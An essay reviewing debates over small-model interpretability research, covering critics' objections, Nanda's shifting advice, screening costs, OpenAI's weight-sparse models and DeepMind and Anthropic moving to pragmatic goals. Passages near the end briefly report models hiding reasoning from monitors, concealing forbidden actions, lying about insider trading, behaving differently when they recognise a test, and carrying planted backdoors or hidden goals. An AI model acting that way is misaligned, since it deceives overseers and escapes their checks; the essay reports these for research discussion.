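Critics of small-model interpretability say that researchers chose systems because they were easy to study, and kept studying them after new work was adding less. Few researchers would deny choosing easy systems. Elhage and colleagues, for example, left MLPs out of their first language models because they had made little progress in understanding them. Easy systems can still be useful, as fruit flies were to geneticists. The criticism therefore depends on whether researchers continued for too long, and checking that would require a record of how much each further study of the same system added.

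### What the critics objected to

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works on the inner structure of neural networks and called the field largely unproductive. They noted that researchers had often demonstrated their successes in toy models, but they mainly complained that the tools weren't helping engineers. They wanted researchers to test whether a tool could diagnose a fault, fix a bug or withstand an adversary. Their survey first appeared in July 2022, before the studies of superposition, Othello-GPT and the name circuit, so it didn't assess them.

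Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, did criticise several of the testbed studies in a series of posts in 2023. His central argument was that people use neural networks for problems they can't solve by writing a program, whereas the toy tasks are easy to program. For example, anyone can write a program that picks the name mentioned only once, so it's easy to guess what a network might be doing. In a real system, coming up with that guess is the hard part, and toy tasks let researchers skip it.

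This fits the name circuit better than it fits modular addition, because a network's method can be nontrivial even when the task is trivial for a person. Someone asked to add two numbers modulo 113 wouldn't think of using waves, as the network does, and researchers needed three attempts to explain the networks trained on group operations.

Casper also complained that the papers didn't explain how their authors chose their tasks. If researchers try ten behaviours and publish only the one with a tidy explanation, readers will think networks are easier to understand than they are. Researchers could fix this with very little effort by reporting how many tasks they tried.

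A further objection was that the work depended on expert labour. One reader of the posts suggested that the human labour needed should barely grow with the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and Chinchilla has 5,120, so Chinchilla would take about 36 times as much labour if labour grew in proportion to the number of heads, but only 1.7 times as much if it grew with the logarithm. Casper thought the safety community should prioritise automating the search for hypotheses, and worried about the timing because several programmes were then bringing many junior researchers into the field.

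Casper didn't object to toy models in themselves. The posts praise the modular addition study for leaving little room for doubt and accept that exploratory work should continue, as long as it doesn't take up most of the effort. Chris Potts takes a similar position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, urging researchers to analyse problems that matter instead of choosing only toy ones and hoping that someone else will apply the methods.

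In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) question the whole attempt to reverse-engineer AI systems, which they say has gone on for more than a decade. If they are right, moving the same work to larger models wouldn't help.

Cammarata gives the most specific example of a testbed misleading the field, and it isn't a toy model. The unreadable late layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 helped persuade many researchers to train second models, such as sparse autoencoders, instead of studying networks' own neurons. If Cammarata is right that the old architecture was mostly the cause, a realistic but outdated testbed led them to spend years working around a problem that newer networks mostly don't have.

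### Nanda's two positions

Many newcomers took their first projects from Nanda's list, so the change in Nanda's advice matters. In December 2022, Nanda thought that small language models deserved significant exploration, and released 12 of them, with one to four layers. In Nanda's view, they might contain circuits that recur in larger models, as induction heads do, and might also teach researchers how to reverse-engineer a transformer. Nanda was less sure of the second benefit, because some techniques that worked well in toy models seemed to work less well elsewhere. Nanda recommended the work on the condition that researchers carefully test how far its lessons generalised.

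In September 2025, Nanda called work on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks a past fad, gave the grokking study as an example, and no longer recommended this kind of work. Researchers already knew that such models are sometimes interpretable, and Nanda doubted that more specific findings would generalise from such artificial systems.

The two statements are about different kinds of toy model, so the second doesn't reverse the first. In 2022, Nanda was defending small transformers trained on ordinary text and code. The 2025 warning is about networks trained on algorithmic problems like modular addition, and its list of fads doesn't include small language models. Nanda did change course on the algorithmic networks, which had featured heavily on the 2022 list.

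The other fads on Nanda's list don't fit well with the charge that cheap entry drew effort towards unrepresentative systems. They include finding circuits like the one for Mary and John, and making small improvements to sparse autoencoders. Researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet, at considerable expense, so a line of work can evidently outlast its usefulness even when it isn't cheap.

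Nanda offers a plausible account of how this happens. A topic becomes popular for a year or so and produces some results, then researchers reach its limits and move on. Newcomers learn about the field from published papers, which lag behind current work, so they may take up a topic just as experienced researchers are leaving it. Low cost probably makes this worse, because nobody has to persuade a funder or a supervisor before running a one-dollar experiment.

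### Nobody has counted

No one appears to have published a yearly count of the models studied in interpretability papers. Casper's remark about the lion's share was an impression. NDIF's survey of 184 studies measured how far the models lagged behind the best ones but did not count the studies that used toy models. The problems on Nanda's list were suggestions, and most have no linked work.

Without such a count, nobody can say what share of the field's effort went into toy models, or whether that share rose as they became cheaper to study. Even a rising share wouldn't show that toy models drew effort away from larger ones, because cheap projects may have brought in people who would otherwise have done no interpretability research.

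### What small systems are still good for

Small systems are good for training people, which is why Nanda's warning about fads exempts beginners. A throwaway first project is meant for learning, so it doesn't matter if the topic is stale. It does matter when people choose the same topics for projects meant to discover something.

Toy models are also good for testing methods, because nobody knows a frontier model's mechanisms well enough to check a method's results against them. Barez and colleagues suggest building shared benchmarks from toy models with known mechanisms and artificial tasks with known circuits. But if the designers build in mechanisms unlike those that ordinary training produces, a method could score well on the benchmark and fail on a real model.

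New methods often work badly at first, and few laboratories will use much computing power on a method that doesn't work yet. Researchers can fix the early problems on a small model and drop any methods that don't work on larger ones.

*the pea the mouse and the llm*, a commentary by a researcher who works with small models, responds to people who keep asking for proof that the researcher's results apply to large language models. It cites Judah Folkman, whose first two drugs for blocking blood vessel growth cured cancer in mice. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman replied that "if you are a mouse, and you have cancer", doctors could probably cure you. The analogy is a good defence of researchers who state their results as narrowly as Folkman did, though his drugs still had to be tested on people. It is weaker for toy networks that do arithmetic, because a mouse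 has much more in common with a person than a network trained on a vocabulary of 113 symbols has with a language model.

### What screening can save

The economic case for small models is that they can screen ideas cheaply. Suppose a researcher has 20 ideas, and testing each one on a large model costs $1,000 in computing. Testing them all directly costs $20,000. If a test on a small model costs $10, and four ideas pass, the bill in dollars is

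$$20 \times 10 + 4 \times 1{,}000 = 4{,}200$$

The prices are invented, but they illustrate that the saving depends on running the four large tests. A researcher who never runs them has spent $200 and learned only about small models. Nanda has described people who write detailed proposals about toy models without planning to check whether the same thing happens in real language models, and called this a crucial mistake.

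Screening also rejects ideas that work only at scale. A researcher who screened ideas on GPT-2 small, for example, would have rejected every idea about evaluation awareness. Suppose five of the 20 ideas would work in the large model, but only three of those five are among the four that pass the small test. Screening then costs $1,400 per success, compared with $4,000 for direct testing, but it misses two good ideas, which could be the most important ones.

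The calculation so far leaves out the researcher's time. At the MATS stipend, that adds about $3,000 for two weeks of work, or $300 per working day:

| What each test costs | Test all 20 directly | Screen 20, then retest 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | $20,000 | $4,200 |
| Computing, plus two weeks of work for any test | $80,000 | $76,200 |
| Computing, plus two days of work for a small test and two weeks for a large one | $80,000 | $28,200 |

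If a small test takes as long as a large one, screening saves only 5%, and a fifth passing idea would make it take longer than testing everything directly. So nearly all the benefit of a small model comes from getting an answer sooner. That was a big advantage in 2022, when working inside a large model took a lot of engineering. Free remote access to large models and better software have since made that work easier, which moves the comparison towards the middle row of the table. A small-model project that made sense in 2022 could therefore be a poor choice in 2026.

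In their survey's section on opportunity costs, Barez and colleagues compare interpretability with other safety work, not small models with large ones. They warn that heavy investment in interpretability could leave systems less safe if it takes resources from safeguards that would help sooner, such as safety training. They also describe a "complete understanding" trap, in which developers delay useful systems while waiting for an explanation that may never be finished. They want funders to estimate, before any large investment, how much the same resources would improve safety elsewhere. Small-model work uses so little computing that the resource at stake is mostly the researchers' time. A senior researcher could do a great deal else with that time, but a student with a laptop may have few alternatives.

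### Starting small on purpose

Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends small models on different grounds. Gao wants to understand neural networks completely, and thinks researchers could get as far as an interpretable GPT-1, which would teach them a lot about how to make an interpretable GPT-2. On this view, researchers must fully explain a small network before they can fully explain a large one, so the small model is a necessary step rather than a cheap substitute.

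Gao works at OpenAI, which published research on weight-sparse transformers in November 2025. Training forces most of the weights in these models to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others, leaving far fewer connections to trace. Gao compares their circuits with the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 26 attention heads of 64 channels each, about 1,700 in total, and does not cover the MLPs. In the sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often understand the whole circuit in a day.

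The sparse circuits also passed a slightly harder test. OpenAI's researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with its average over all the training text. Wang and colleagues had averaged over similar sentences, which preserved more information that their circuit could use.

Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable, whereas Wang and colleagues explained an existing one. Neurons picked at random from a sparse model are also much harder to understand than those in the chosen circuits. And every existing method still scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of understanding that Gao's field can devise. Gao takes this as a reason to continue, since it leaves plenty of room for measurable progress, but it also shows that an interpretable GPT-1 is still far away.

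Weight-sparse transformers are less representative than GPT-2 small, and Gao doesn't expect the method to scale to frontier models. But Gao also expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to look very different from current models, so researchers need knowledge that will outlast those models. Today's frontier models may therefore be unrepresentative too, which is a fair objection to studying only them. However, this isn't evidence that findings from sparse models will last longer than findings from frontier models.

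Researchers might also connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. Gao suggests tying their internal representations together on a narrow set of inputs, so that the readable sparse model helps explain the ordinary one. But Barez and colleagues warn that readable stand-ins in general can give the same outputs as the original by a different method. The original could therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the stand-in.

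One reader of Gao's essay objected that complete understanding is out of reach in principle, because being certain about one part of a network requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere else that might change the answer. Backup heads and negative heads make this a practical problem too. The same reader liked most of the research that Gao listed, thought much of it was more likely than other approaches to apply to very different future systems, and disagreed with Gao mainly about the goal. Another reader wanted to go further than Gao and start again with one-layer models, then move on to two-layer models only after fully understanding those with one layer.

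### DeepMind and Anthropic change course

Nanda had once hoped that researchers would completely reverse-engineer AI models, but he had given up that hope by July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast. He thought that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still be useful alongside other safety methods. That September, he called complete reverse-engineering "basically doomed". In his reading of the evidence, models have some understandable structure that drives their important actions, plus a very long tail of niche rules that nobody will ever list in full.

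His team at Google DeepMind made the change official in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues (2025) give several reasons. More capable models had made new questions testable. Ambitious reverse-engineering had made disappointing progress at DeepMind and elsewhere. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, those of large models acting over many steps in complicated environments.

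The team now begins with a task that gives measurable feedback, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has trained into a model. Success on the task should be real evidence of progress towards making AGI go well. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. They can still follow their curiosity, but for a limited time and with a task at the end to check what they have found.

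Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this way of choosing projects, arguing that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small practical steps. Ngo's argument is a good defence of the first people to take apart a modular addition network, since they had no idea what they would find, but it is much weaker for the twentieth such project, whose author already knows roughly what to expect.

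Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully explaining how networks work, but over the past year had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Many of Lindsey's reasons concern new problems. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read the text may miss misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms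 has proved difficult.

### Was the earlier work misdirected?

The two teams' moves are weaker evidence against small testbeds than they might seem. Both teams had already worked on large models, DeepMind's on Chinchilla and Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave up complete explanation as their main goal after pursuing it in large models as well as small ones. OpenAI's sparse models show that the laboratories haven't all reached the same conclusion.

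Nanda wrote in 2025 that interpretability researchers once had only dull problems like modular addition to practise on. Current models, he noted, lie about insider trading and behave differently when they recognise a test, neither of which GPT-2 small does.

But changed circumstances don't excuse everything. In 2023, Casper suggested that the testbed researchers could have tried debugging their models or planting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour), both of which were possible at the time. Casper also said that six years of work on circuits had shown no clear trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. Two years later, one of the most useful interpretability tools for monitoring deployed models was the linear probe, which is about a decade old and did not come from the circuits work. Nanda found this "kind of embarrassing". Hendrycks, responding to DeepMind's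 announcement, said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

The criticism that easy entry drew researchers towards unrepresentative systems is weakest for the first studies of each testbed, which took few resources and produced methods that researchers later used on much larger models. It is stronger for the projects that followed, especially those on algorithmic tasks. By 2025, experienced researchers learned little from an explanation of one more network, but newcomers working from older papers and problem lists could not easily know this.
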